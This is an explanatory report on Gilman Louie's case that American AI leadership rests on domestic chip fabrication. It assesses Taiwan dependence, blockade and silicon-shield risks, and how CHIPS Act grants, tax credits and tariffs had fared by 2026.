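# Gilman Louie on semiconductors and supply chains as the base of AI power

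## Who Gilman Louie is and how the chip industry is divided

Gilman Louie is an American venture investor who has spent much of the past quarter-century working between Silicon Valley and the US intelligence agencies. He argues that American leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) rests on semiconductors, and that the United States is unsafe while factories in East Asia make the best ones. A semiconductor, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries an integrated circuit. Chips include the processors that train and run AI systems as well as much simpler parts in washing machines. Officials in Washington often call them microelectronics. Louie pressed his argument hardest in 2022, when Congress was deciding whether to subsidise chip factories. He made it both as a government adviser and as the head of a new fund that meant to invest in chips.

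### Career and offices

Louie started out in video games. The Record's *Gilman Louie and the dance with Wolf Warriors*, a 2022 interview, credits him with bringing Tetris to America. In 1999 he became the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture fund that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) backed to reach technology start-ups, and he ran it until 2006. He also co-founded Alsop Louie Partners, a venture firm for young technology companies. According to George Mason University's *Gilman Louie*, the firm has invested in cyber security, predictive analytics, education and entertainment.

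Louie comes to semiconductors as an investor and security adviser with a degree in business administration, not as a chipmaker. The closest his earlier government work came to hardware was a report he co-wrote on 5G, the mobile network standard, for the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advised the Pentagon. He later treated 5G as a warning. In the 2022 interview with The Record, he said the US government was telling other countries not to buy Chinese 5G equipment only because Americans had been too shortsighted to invest in their own.

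Louie has held three other posts directly relevant to chips. From 2018 to 2021 he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. He then co-founded America's Frontier Fund (AFF), a non-profit investment organisation for chips and other hard technology, with Jordan Blashek. GovCon Wire reported in *America's Frontier Fund to Invest in AI, Microelectronics to Secure US Tech* that microelectronics was among the fund's first fields. In 2022 he joined the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise the president on how well the intelligence agencies are working.

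Some inference is needed to tell which of these offices he still holds in December 2026. Alsop Louie Partners' undated biography, *Gilman Louie*, lists him as a partner at the firm, chief executive of AFF, chairman of both the National Intelligence University and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, and a former member of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. The Federation of American Scientists' *Board Chair*, also undated, lists him as a current member of the advisory board, so the firm's biography is probably the later one. For AFF and the Federation, the latest dated evidence is a set of 2024 tax returns, which Civic Intelligence's *Gilman Louie* matches to him by name only. He very likely led AFF in 2024 and has very likely left the advisory board, and his other posts may have changed since.

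### His part in the commission

The NSCAI had 15 members. Leaders of congressional committees nominated most of them, and the Defense Secretary nominated two. Then-Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross nominated only Louie, according to NSCAI. The Commerce Department administers most American export controls on commercial technology and later began running the chip subsidies.

The commissioners divided their work into "lines of effort". When four of them appeared before two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021, the chairman, James Langevin, introduced Louie as the commissioner for three of these lines: protecting and building on AI advantages, marshalling global cooperation, and threat analysis and response (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). A George Mason University biography, written while the commission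 was still sitting, adds that his work on technological advantage covered "Trusted Semi-Conductors", meaning chips from suppliers the government can trust not to tamper with them. The work also covered AI itself, hypersonics, 5G, quantum computing and biology.

So chips were within his remit, but the commission's final report was collective, and its chip recommendations shouldn't be read as Louie's own words. At the hearing, the commission's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made the case for American fabs. He also gave the often-repeated figure of 110 miles for the distance between China and the plant that makes most of the best chips. Louie's opening statement covered disinformation, data security, the theft of technology and the need for better intelligence. He also asked Congress to modernise export controls and the screening of foreign investment, but he named microelectronics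 only once, in a list of fields where start-ups ought to disclose money from China or Russia.

Still, there is good evidence that he agreed with what the commission wrote about chips. Fourteen months later, he spoke only for himself in *Prepared Statement*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. In it, Louie (2022) cited the final report, which he had signed, for the same 110 miles and referred senators to its recommendations on working with allies.

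### From design to finished processor

No single country makes an AI chip from start to finish, so his argument is hard to follow without knowing who does what in the industry. One example is the B200, a processor that the American company Nvidia sells for AI data centres.

Nvidia's engineers design the chip. They use specialised software because nobody could arrange and test its billions of components by hand. The United States leads in both design software and chip design. The two best-known suppliers of the software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and so are Qualcomm, Broadcom and Apple, which, like Nvidia, design chips and leave the manufacturing to others.

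The United States and its allies lead in making the equipment that turns a chip design into silicon. The critical machines do photolithography. They project a pattern of light onto a silicon disc, or wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating, and they build up the circuit layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use it. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron, supply much of the other equipment. Robert Work, the NSCAI's vice-chairman, told the House Armed Services Committee in a written answer that advanced lithography machines, both extreme ultraviolet and the generation before, were a clear example of a chokepoint held by the United States and its allies.

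The machines go into a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers. The B200 is made in a fab owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips designed by other companies. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), TSMC held over 60 percent of the world's contract chip manufacturing in 2024. Samsung of South Korea was second with around 13 percent, and another Taiwanese foundry, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), was third with about 6 percent. Taiwan leads this step by a wide margin, and no American company is among the top three.

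The last step is packaging. This once meant little more than putting a chip in a protective case with metal contacts, but for AI processors it has become difficult to do. According to Stanford University, the most demanding applications need more computing power than fits on one piece of silicon, and the manufacturing processes for processors and memory are too different to combine them on one piece. Manufacturers therefore make several pieces separately and mount them side by side on an interposer, a base layer with very fine wiring that carries data between them quickly and with little energy. The memory is itself a stack of chips with wires running vertically through it. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this stacked memory, followed by the American company Micron, and TSMC does much of the packaging for Nvidia's processors in Taiwan.

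A new fab in the United States would therefore not be enough to produce a finished AI processor there, because the chips it made would still need memory and packaging.

### Why a leading designer can own no fab

The industry calls a company like Nvidia "fabless" because it designs chips but has no fab to make them in. Some of the world's most valuable technology companies therefore can't make their own products. The reasons are mostly economic. Design needs skilled teams and good software, while a fab costs billions of dollars, takes several years to build, and needs air with a thousandth as many particles as the air in a hospital operating room. According to Stanford University, companies also go fabless on the theory that design has higher profit margins.

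A foundry can also spread the cost of a fab over many customers, which a design company cannot easily do for itself. If one customer's chip sells badly, another's can fill the production line. A company with its own fab has to fill it with its own products or absorb the loss. Few companies still try to both design and manufacture chips. Intel is the main American example. Stanford's reviewers describe it as "in trouble", and some analysts and former directors want to split its design business from its fabs.

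Going fabless was a sensible decision for each company, but Louie objects to the combined effect. In his Senate testimony, he called the decisions "well-intentioned" and said that decades of trimming costs had left the supply chain efficient but increasingly brittle.

### What the American share of fabrication measures

According to Stanford University, fabs in the United States accounted for 37 percent of world chip production in 1990 and 12 percent by 2021. People on all sides of the debate quote these figures, which are easy to misread.

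These shares are based on where a fab is, not who owns it, so a Samsung fab in Texas adds to the American share and an Intel fab in Ireland does not. The total was also growing very fast, so a country could build new fabs for thirty years and still see its share fall if others built more.

For AI, the bigger problem is that the total covers every sort of chip, from simple controllers for cars to AI processors. The main AI chips belong to a much narrower class called leading-edge logic, meaning processors made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production. The industry labels each generation of that process in nanometres, such as 5 nm or 3 nm. The number used to be the size of the smallest feature on the chip, but for more than a decade it has been a marketing label that doesn't correspond to any physical measurement. Chips with lower numbers are still harder to make. In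 a footnote to his testimony, Louie cited an industry estimate that a 5 nm chip takes roughly twice as many process steps as a 10 nm one.

Few companies can keep up with that, so market shares at the leading edge differ greatly from shares of chip manufacturing as a whole. In 2024, TSMC had 60-odd percent of contract manufacturing but about 90 percent of advanced chips. In May 2022, Louie named two companies to the Senate that could make leading-edge logic, TSMC and Samsung, and placed their fabs in Taiwan and South Korea. UMC, the third-largest foundry, was not on his list. By his account, the American share of leading-edge logic was close to zero, though the country still had about an eighth of all fabrication.

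Which number is right depends on the purpose. The carmakers that stopped production lines during the shortage of the early 2020s were short of older chips. At a technology conference in November 2023, Louie said that pick-up truck makers had run out of chips of 40 nm and larger, not those of 5 or 7 nm, and complained that everybody wanted to chase the "shiny object" of the newest fabs. The transcript is *Cyber-Attacks*, from the newsletter publisher Strategic News Service (SNS).

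### What Louie has said about chips, and when

Most of what Louie has said in public about chips comes from five occasions.

- On 12 March 2021, at the House hearing, he spoke as one of four commissioners, who had also submitted a joint written statement. His own words on chips amounted to the passing mention of microelectronics.
- On 25 May 2022 he testified to the Senate Finance Committee's subcommittee on trade. This is his fullest statement on the subject. Louie made clear that he was speaking in a personal capacity and not for the government, the intelligence board or any other organisation. He used microelectronics as his example of three market failures: too little investment in hardware start-ups, artificially attractive conditions for building abroad, and the high cost of entering advanced manufacturing at home.
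- In June 2022, around the RSA cyber security conference in San Francisco, The Record's interviewer asked what he would do with $1 billion. He answered that it was not enough. With $25 billion he would build a state-of-the-art fab in the United States, with Americans building and running it and American companies as its customers.
- In the summer of 2022, before the CHIPS Act passed, he explained AFF's priorities in an interview for Fox Business' *Nonprofit investment fund aims to bring tech edge, jobs back to US*. "It starts with chips, because everything's built on top of chips," he said, and went on to manufacturing, 6G, AI and new materials.
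- In November 2023, at the conference already mentioned, he said that computing power had turned out to matter more than data for the current generation of AI. He also defended export controls as long as they covered only a handful of technologies. He was again giving his personal views.

Three of the five date from a few months in 2022, when Congress was considering the subsidy bill and AFF was looking for backers. In them Louie was advocating a particular decision, and his fund stood to gain from more interest in hardware. This doesn't make them wrong, but it helps explain their urgency. All but the 2023 conversation came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the rush for AI processors that followed. Louie seems to have said little in public about chips since that conversation.

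## Why Louie says AI leadership depends on where chips are made

Louie never set his argument out step by step. Its pieces lie in his own statements and in the microelectronics chapter, number 13, of the NSCAI's joint final report. Assembled, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in AI needs ever more computing power. This comes from the commission's chapter, and Louie said much the same himself in November 2023.
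2. That computing power has to come from leading-edge logic. This is the commission's premise.
3. The United States gets nearly all its leading-edge logic from East Asia, and most of it from Taiwan. The commission and Louie both said so, and Louie gave his own evidence in May 2022.
4. An adversary, a war or a natural disaster could stop the supply. The commission wrote of foreign governments and natural disasters. North Korean missiles and the comparison with Russia are Louie's additions.
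5. American leadership in AI is therefore insecure without fabs at home. The commission drew this conclusion about AI, and Louie drew it about technology in general.

Louie himself mostly discusses supply. His Senate testimony mentions AI only in the commission's name. He connected supply to AI that summer, when he told Fox Business that "everything's built on top of chips". As a reason for building fabs in America, this is weaker than it sounds, because a country can run AI on imported chips, as the United States does.

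At the House Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2021, Schmidt said that AI systems were "critically dependent upon powerful hardware". According to the transcript, Louie never took up the point or mentioned Taiwan. When Langevin asked why foreign talent mattered, Louie called America's ability to attract it a "fundamental U.S. advantage". Most of his other answers were about software purchasing, 5G, cyber attacks and Chinese investors. The commissioners had probably divided up the topics, but anyone who heard only Louie that day would have concluded that AI leadership came from people and software.

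### Computing power and the best chips

The premise about computing power has held up well. Developers have competed for AI processors since the release of ChatGPT. Progress also comes from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, but the leading laboratories have kept buying more.

According to the OECD, the processors that run AI in data centres use the 3, 4 and 5 nm generations, and a fab can't make chips at 5 nm or below without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Older processes can also produce chips that train AI, but a developer then needs more of them, and more electricity, for the same work. The premise that AI needs leading-edge logic is therefore true only for developers who want to keep up with rivals at a bearable cost. It also leaves out stacked memory and packaging, for which AI developers depend on East Asia as well.

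### How much comes from Taiwan

Industry figures for 2022 support Louie's claim that only TSMC and Samsung could make leading-edge logic. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan produced 69 percent of the world's logic below 10 nm that year and South Korea the other 31 percent. The figures left out Intel's "Intel 7" process because it was classed as 10 nm. By 2023, H.-S. Philip Wong and Jim Plummer also included Intel, naming it with TSMC and Samsung as the three companies with commercial fabs below 10 nm in their chapter on chip technology for the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*.

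Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depends heavily on which chips count as advanced. For 16 nm and better, the research firm TrendForce put it at 68 percent in 2023 and expected 60 percent by 2027, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*. Narrower definitions give much higher figures. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) says that TSMC made 92 percent of the most advanced chips designed by American companies, and the center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the advanced logic chips that AI requires at about 90 percent.

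The most recent figure comes from Jason Grebe, a senior vice president at Intel, who told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that more than 90 percent of advanced logic production was in Taiwan (S&P Global, 2026). Intel competes with TSMC and wants public support for American fabs, so Grebe had a reason to pick a high number. But his figure agrees with the Stimson Center's, and the narrow definitions are the relevant ones for AI. The premise also holds under the wide definitions, which still put Taiwan's share well over half.

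### What could stop the supply

The usual example of a natural threat is Taiwan's 2021 drought. Fabs use a lot of water, and foreign reporters worried so much about TSMC that their coverage seemed tone-deaf to Taiwanese people without water, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The US Commerce Department warned that a natural disaster or a "geopolitical event" could hurt the industry. But TSMC kept producing through the drought. In his testimony, Louie worried about war and coercion and did not mention natural disasters.

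Louie pointed to the 110 miles between China and TSMC, and to the North Korean artillery and missiles within range of Samsung's South Korean fabs. Those fabs lie south of Seoul, so long-range rockets and missiles are a more realistic threat to them than ordinary guns. The Korean danger to AI has grown since 2022 because South Korean companies make most of the stacked memory in AI processors. Louie didn't give this reason, and counted Samsung only as a maker of logic chips. A war in Korea would delay production of AI processors even if every fab in Taiwan kept working.

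Louie used Russia as his example of a deliberate cut-off. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before he testified, and the United States had joined the European Union, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and others in blocking Russia's imports of key technologies, including semiconductors. Louie said this was bringing Russian technological development to a "screeching halt". He called it a cautionary tale, because another nation might one day do the same to America. He cited an article on the same lesson that William Inboden and Adam Klein had published in The Hill three days before he testified.

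The analogy shows that a political decision can quickly cut a large economy off from chips, but in other respects it fits America's position badly. The governments that imposed the sanctions control the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and nearly all of them are American allies or partners. China can't cut America off by refusing export licences, because it doesn't govern TSMC. It would have to blockade or seize Taiwan, which would put its own supply at risk. Russia also had little leverage over the chip industry, whereas American companies supply design software and much of the equipment.

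Louie also spoke too early to know how well the sanctions would work. Western chips kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones long afterwards, supplied through traders in third countries. That route would help an AI developer much less, because a large data centre needs tens of thousands of the best chips, while a missile needs only a handful of chips.

The comparison with Russia would fit better if China captured Taiwan's fabs intact. Robert Work had something like this in mind when the commission unveiled its report. He said the United States was "110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind" China in hardware, according to the consultancy WestExec. But captured fabs would still need foreign machines, spare parts and engineers, and the countries that supply them would probably refuse to help. China could cut America off from the best chips much more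 easily than it could keep making them itself.

### Leading and insuring a lead

Louie's conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a country must make chips at home to lead in AI. The second is that making chips at home protects a leading country from losing its lead if foreign supply fails.

Events contradict the claim that leadership requires fabs at home. American laboratories lead in AI in 2026, even though more than 90 percent of advanced logic production is still in Taiwan. Fabs aren't enough for leadership either, since Taiwan has them but has no leading AI laboratory. Grebe told the subcommittee that those who don't build the chips do "not control the future of AI". The United States builds few of the best chips by his own figure, but its companies have done more than any others to shape the technology.

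The claim may still hold over a longer period. Designers learn from the people who manufacture their chips, so a country that gives up manufacturing could gradually get worse at design. Louie may have been thinking of this when he told the senators that, over the long term, being surpassed by China was an even greater risk than being cut off. The 2026 figures don't rule this out. But Nvidia has designed chips without manufacturing them since its founding in 1993, and its designs don't seem to have suffered.

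The insurance claim is much stronger. Fire insurance isn't a waste of money just because the house hasn't burned down, and a 90 percent share in one place is a lot to insure. Christopher Ford also uses the language of insurance in his chapter of the Hoover Institution book, "An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers". Reading Louie as making this claim is also fairer to him, since his 2022 warning was mainly about losing access.

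On this reading, however, the argument doesn't quite show that chips should be made "at home". Louie said that reshoring the entire microelectronics supply chain would cost $1 trillion, and he wanted allies to share the work. A fab in Germany would survive a war over Taiwan just as one in Arizona would, so he needs a further reason to prefer Arizona, such as the risk that an ally might keep scarce chips for itself in an emergency.

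### A blockade of Taiwan

If Chinese ships and aircraft closed Taiwan's ports and airports, exports of finished processors would stop at once, even if China landed no troops and damaged no fabs. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its fabs need foreign chemicals and spare parts, so TSMC would probably have to cut production before long.

Losing Taiwan's chips would do damage far beyond AI. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's lobby, commissioned a confidential report on such a loss. It could trigger the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression, according to the report as described in a post on the industry site SemiWiki. The lobby was campaigning for subsidies that year, which is a reason for caution, but it probably would not have kept the report confidential if it had wanted only a frightening number for its campaign.

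Without new chips from Taiwan, the processors already in American data centres would keep training and running models as long as they had electricity and maintenance. But growth would stop or nearly stop, because developers would have to divide a fixed and slowly failing stock of chips between training new models and serving their users.

Leadership also depends on how Chinese developers fare, and they would lose Taiwanese chips too. American companies would start with the larger stock, so a blockade might at first leave their lead unchanged. That lead could shrink over the following years if Chinese fabs kept making inferior chips in growing numbers while American developers got few new ones. The delay would leave some time to respond, though probably less than it takes to build and equip a new fab.

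The fabs already running in the United States would therefore matter most. SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that relays the New York Times, cites an estimate by Handel Jones of the research firm International Business Strategies that TSMC makes about 30,000 wafers a month in Arizona, roughly a tenth of the 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers it makes in Taiwan. AI developers could perhaps get more than a tenth of their usual supply, because phones and personal computers take up much of TSMC's advanced output and Washington could have AI orders filled first. But TSMC still ships Arizona's chips to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade in December 2026 would leave those chips unfinished until another company could package them.

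American fabs would also still need imports, such as ASML's lithography machines. Grebe asked Congress for tariff relief on specialised inputs that manufacturers can't buy in the United States. Helium is another weak point. In March 2026 Iranian missiles badly damaged the Ras Laffan industrial complex in Qatar, which produces 30 percent of the world's helium. Brandon Daniels, who runs the supply-chain risk firm Exiger, told S&P Global that he expected higher prices and some rationing over the next three to six months. He thought chipmakers would suffer less than most buyers because their margins are high.

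A blockade of Taiwan wouldn't close the routes from the Netherlands or Qatar, so American fabs could probably keep running. But they provide limited insurance because they are small and their chips are packaged in Taiwan.

### The silicon shield

Some people think dependence on Taiwan helps to keep the peace. In this view, TSMC is a "silicon shield" because China and the United States would both lose so much if a war wrecked its fabs that neither wants to risk one. In 2022 the Stimson Center estimated that Chinese chipmakers could produce only about 6 percent of the chips that China's consumer electronics industry needed, and that TSMC supplied 70 percent of the shortfall. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan that August, Beijing retaliated by limiting imports of fish and fruit but not semiconductors. Fortune (2022) attributed this to China's reliance on Taiwanese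 manufacturing.

If Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack on the island, moving fabs to America makes war more likely. That also increases the risk of losing Taiwan's chips, which is the loss the American fabs are meant to protect against. This is a serious objection to Louie's case, and his testimony doesn't answer it.

The evidence for the shield is weak, though. In August 2022 Beijing was quarrelling over a visit, and cutting off chips to its own factories to make a point would have been foolish. A war over Taiwan would be about sovereignty, and governments have often accepted ruinous losses for that. China probably also has less reason than before to protect TSMC's most advanced fabs, because American export controls keep many advanced AI processors from Chinese buyers.

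Relying on the shield is also dangerous for Washington, as Goldstein (2026) warns in the title of *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. The United States may feel bound to fight for Taiwan's fabs if it can't do without them. Having other sources of chips would let it decide on other grounds whether Taiwan is worth a war.

How much this matters depends on how many fabs move. The Stimson Center expects manufacturers to keep making most advanced chips in Taiwan for the foreseeable future, despite TSMC's investment in Arizona. If that is right, the new American fabs will do little to weaken the shield, but they will also replace only a small part of the chip supply a blockade would cut off.

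## Paying for chip factories in the United States

American fabs could insure against the loss of Taiwan's chips, but in 2022 chip companies had good financial reasons to build elsewhere. In his Senate testimony, Louie sorted those reasons into three "market failures".

### Three market failures

American hardware start-ups are short of capital. In 2021 American venture funds put $9 billion into hardware and $124 billion into software. Chip start-ups in China raised six times as much as comparable American companies that year.

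Louie knows this market from experience, but the figures don't prove that it is failing. A software start-up can often sell something within months, while a chip start-up may need years and a great deal of money before it has a product. Investors who prefer software may be right about the returns. Louie can call this a market failure only if hardware companies provide some benefit that their investors can't charge for. Security of supply is the obvious candidate, though he doesn't say so. Start-ups also don't build leading-edge fabs, so more venture capital would have helped chip design and chipmaking equipment long before it helped fabrication.

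The second failure he identified is foreign subsidies. He said that without the funding then before Congress, a fab in the United States would cost 30 to 50 percent more over ten years than one in East Asia. He took the figure from a 2020 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members stood to receive the money, so it may be too high.

Most of his other evidence on this point concerns China. American industry had invested $14 billion in electronics manufacturing projects there, while China had invested $141 million in similar projects in the United States. Beijing also often made foreign manufacturers form joint ventures, which gave Chinese companies access to their intellectual property. But the leading-edge fabs went to Taiwan and South Korea, so the Chinese figures do little to explain why America lost production of the chips that AI needs.

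High barriers to entry are the third failure. Each new generation of chips costs more to bring into production, and American rules cause delays. Louie said that a fab takes about five months longer to build in the United States than in Japan, largely because of permits. Subsidies don't fix these delays, which are a failure of government rather than of markets. Louie told the senators that federal incentives would help with the cost of a fab, but that the country needed other measures to become "an enduring home for advanced manufacturing".

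### What Louie and the commission asked for

Louie wanted public money to attract private investment. In his view, a grant needn't pay for most of a chip factory, because it shows investors that the government is committed, and they put up the rest. He also asked for trade and investment tax credits, and for more training at every level, including for the plumbers, electricians and construction workers who build the factories.

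Louie also wanted the new industry to spread beyond Silicon Valley, and he called for technology hubs across the country. He said five coastal cities had generated 90 percent of the growth in the "innovation sector" over the previous decade. His examples of hubs were a $17 billion Samsung fab in Taylor, Texas, and a financial technology centre at the University of Delaware. He probably chose them partly because the subcommittee's chairman, Tom Carper, came from Delaware and its senior Republican, John Cornyn, came from Texas.

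Louie put no price on these remedies, but the NSCAI had been more specific in its joint report of March 2021. The commissioners asked for a national microelectronics strategy, a 40 percent refundable tax credit for investment in fabs and chipmaking equipment, and roughly $12 billion over five years for research. If the credit exceeded the tax a company owed, the company would get the balance in cash. Companies from allied countries would also qualify, which was essential because the only two makers of leading-edge logic chips at the time were Taiwanese and South Korean. The two yearly sums the commissioners named for research, $1.1 billion and $1 billion, come to $10.5 billion over five years rather than the roughly $12 billion requested.

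### From authorisation to money

Congress had already agreed to subsidise chip factories when the commission reported, but it hadn't provided the money. The defence authorisation act for the 2021 fiscal year allowed the Commerce Department to pay for factories and research, but American spending programmes usually also need a second law to appropriate the funds.

The Senate passed the missing chip funding in June 2021 as part of the US Innovation and Competition Act. The House passed its own version, the America COMPETES Act, in February 2022. Both bills also included hundreds of pages on trade, science and China, and disagreements over those parts delayed the chip funding. Louie urged Congress to finish the bill when he testified in May 2022, almost a year after the Senate vote. Congressional leaders dropped most of the disputed parts, and President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act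 on 9 August 2022.

Louie supported the funding, but the law did not originate with him. Its main provisions were written before he testified, and the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) traces them to members of Congress worried about competition with China, military supply and the pandemic shortage. The commission's report may have strengthened the case for the law in 2021, but so did many other reports.

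Chipmakers began hiring in expectation of subsidies as early as June 2021, before the law was signed, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service. This fits Louie's idea of a signal, but it also makes the law's own effect harder to measure, since some of the fabs it paid for were already under way.

### How much of the cost gap the law closes

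The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research, and the research money was close to what the commission had requested. It also created a 25 percent tax credit, well short of the 40 percent the commissioners wanted. Foreign companies could receive grants if they spent the money in the United States, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all received them. The government published a national strategy for microelectronics research in March 2024, three years after the commission's report.

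In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 percent. A hypothetical example shows what the different rates are worth. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion over ten years in East Asia and $14 billion in the United States, or 40 percent more, which is in the middle of Louie's range. Of the American cost, $7 billion is for buildings and equipment that qualify for the credit, and the rest is for wages, power, materials and other things that don't.

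| Credit (illustrative) | Value of credit | American cost after credit | Gap left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | $14.00 billion | $4.00 billion |
| 25%, enacted in 2022 | $1.75 billion | $12.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 35%, current rate | $2.45 billion | $11.55 billion | $1.55 billion |
| 40%, NSCAI's request | $2.80 billion | $11.20 billion | $1.20 billion |

Even the commission's rate leaves a gap, and closing it would take a credit of about 57 percent. Grants can cover part of the gap. Samsung's award came to 12.8 percent of its expected investment in Texas. A grant on that scale would add about $0.9 billion in the example and, with the 35 percent credit, cut the gap to about $0.65 billion. The gap also depends heavily on how much more the American fab costs. With the current credit, it would be $0.55 billion if the fab cost 30 percent more and $2.55 billion if it cost 50 percent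 more.

For a large investor, the tax credit is worth far more than the grants. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in the United States. If half of that qualified at 35 percent, the credit would be worth about $46 billion, more than the law's entire $39 billion for manufacturing. In *US semiconductor manufacturing tax credits must be extended and broadened* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the credit the more important and less celebrated part of the law.

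The credit is also about to close to new projects, since a company must start construction by the end of December 2026 to qualify. On 19 November, Cornyn and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years, which went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026). Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for letting the credit expire because it subsidises data centres and the AI build-out. His objection is reasonable for fabs that AI companies would pay for anyway. But an investor choosing between Arizona and Taiwan still faces higher costs in Arizona, even with strong demand for AI processors.

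### What the money had built by 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 49 projects at 24 companies by mid-July 2026, with about $31.7 billion in grants and other direct funding (GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026)). The Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion by April. Of that, $7.9 billion went to Intel under special terms, leaving only about $5.2 billion for all the other companies together.

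The Commerce Department pays most companies when they reach agreed milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. Companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual due date and about half by the date originally expected. Another 125 were still in progress, and nine of them were behind the expected date. Some projects will run until 2033, so it is too early to say how many will succeed.

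The companies' public schedules show longer delays. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service. The dates for TSMC's current and future production come from EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

| Project | First planned start | Later schedule or result | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 2024 | Forecast slipped to 2025; volume output came near the end of 2024 | Too few workers who could install equipment |
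| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Slipped to 2028, then moved up to 2027 | Doubts about federal funding; later, AI demand |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025, as announced in December 2023 | Slow federal awards |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Too little demand |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Late 2030 | Labour shortages and environmental review |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona (packaging) | 2027 | 2028 | Change of site and a larger project |

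Louie predicted several of these problems. TSMC ran short of skilled workers, as he had feared, and clashed with Arizona's building unions over its plan to bring workers from Taiwan. Micron needed a federal review because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland. Congress later exempted some subsidised fabs from environmental review, but the exemption did not cover projects like Micron's. Samsung's Taylor fab, which Louie had used as an example of what the country could do, also fell behind schedule.

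Louie's testimony didn't address Intel's most damaging problem, finding customers. A subsidy lowers the cost of making chips but doesn't guarantee orders for them. He described to The Record a $25 billion fab that would serve American companies, but he didn't explain why they would leave TSMC for it. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio project if it couldn't find more customers, though it was still building there in June 2026.

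For AI, the clearest gain is TSMC's first Arizona fab. Its 4 nm-class process, N4, is no longer TSMC's newest but is advanced enough for AI processors. The second fab is due to start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027. About 59 percent of the programme's grant money awarded by January 2025 was for leading-edge logic, which is where Louie's argument implies most of it should go. In 2025, ITIF cited forecasts that the American share of capacity for logic below 10 nm would rise from almost nothing in 2022 to 28 percent by 2032. That increase depends on fabs that are mostly still unfinished.

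It is hard to tell how much of this the CHIPS Act caused. TSMC announced its first $12 billion investment in Arizona in 2020, before Congress had authorised any subsidy, and the direct award now covers less than 4 percent of its planned spending. An executive attributed the second fab's faster schedule to AI demand. Still, the tax credit must have helped, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth phase on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the credit's deadline. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion at the ceremony, although the company's latest formal statements still gave the total as $265 billion rather than $365 billion.

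### Shares and tariffs

President Trump asked Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act in March 2025 and said tariffs would do more to make companies build factories. His administration kept the programme but changed its terms. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel in return for grants already promised. The shares were worth $8.9 billion at the time and about $44.6 billion by mid-July 2026.

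The government's stake in Intel has done very well on paper, but the deal is less convincing as a way to get fabs built. The new agreement removed Intel's remaining construction milestones and counted its projects as complete once the company had spent as much as the award. The Commerce Department found that Intel had already spent that much and declared all six projects complete, including the one in Ohio, where the fab won't open before 2030. The government kept an option to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority control of its foundry business. This discourages Intel from selling its fabs but doesn't oblige it to build more.

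The administration has since taken shares in several smaller companies, and some of the newest awards have little to do with AI processors. USA Rare Earth, for instance, gets $277 million and a $1.3 billion loan for mining, processing and magnets.

Tariffs narrow the cost gap by making imported chips more expensive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in September 2026 that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in America (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Such a threat costs the Treasury nothing and may explain some of the very large investment pledges. But American AI developers import most of their processors, so they would bear much of the cost if the exemptions were narrow. Louie had asked for credits and public investment, not tariffs.

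### The collapse of the research programme

Research has gone much worse than construction. According to GAO, Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress provided and had spent only about 5 percent of the total.

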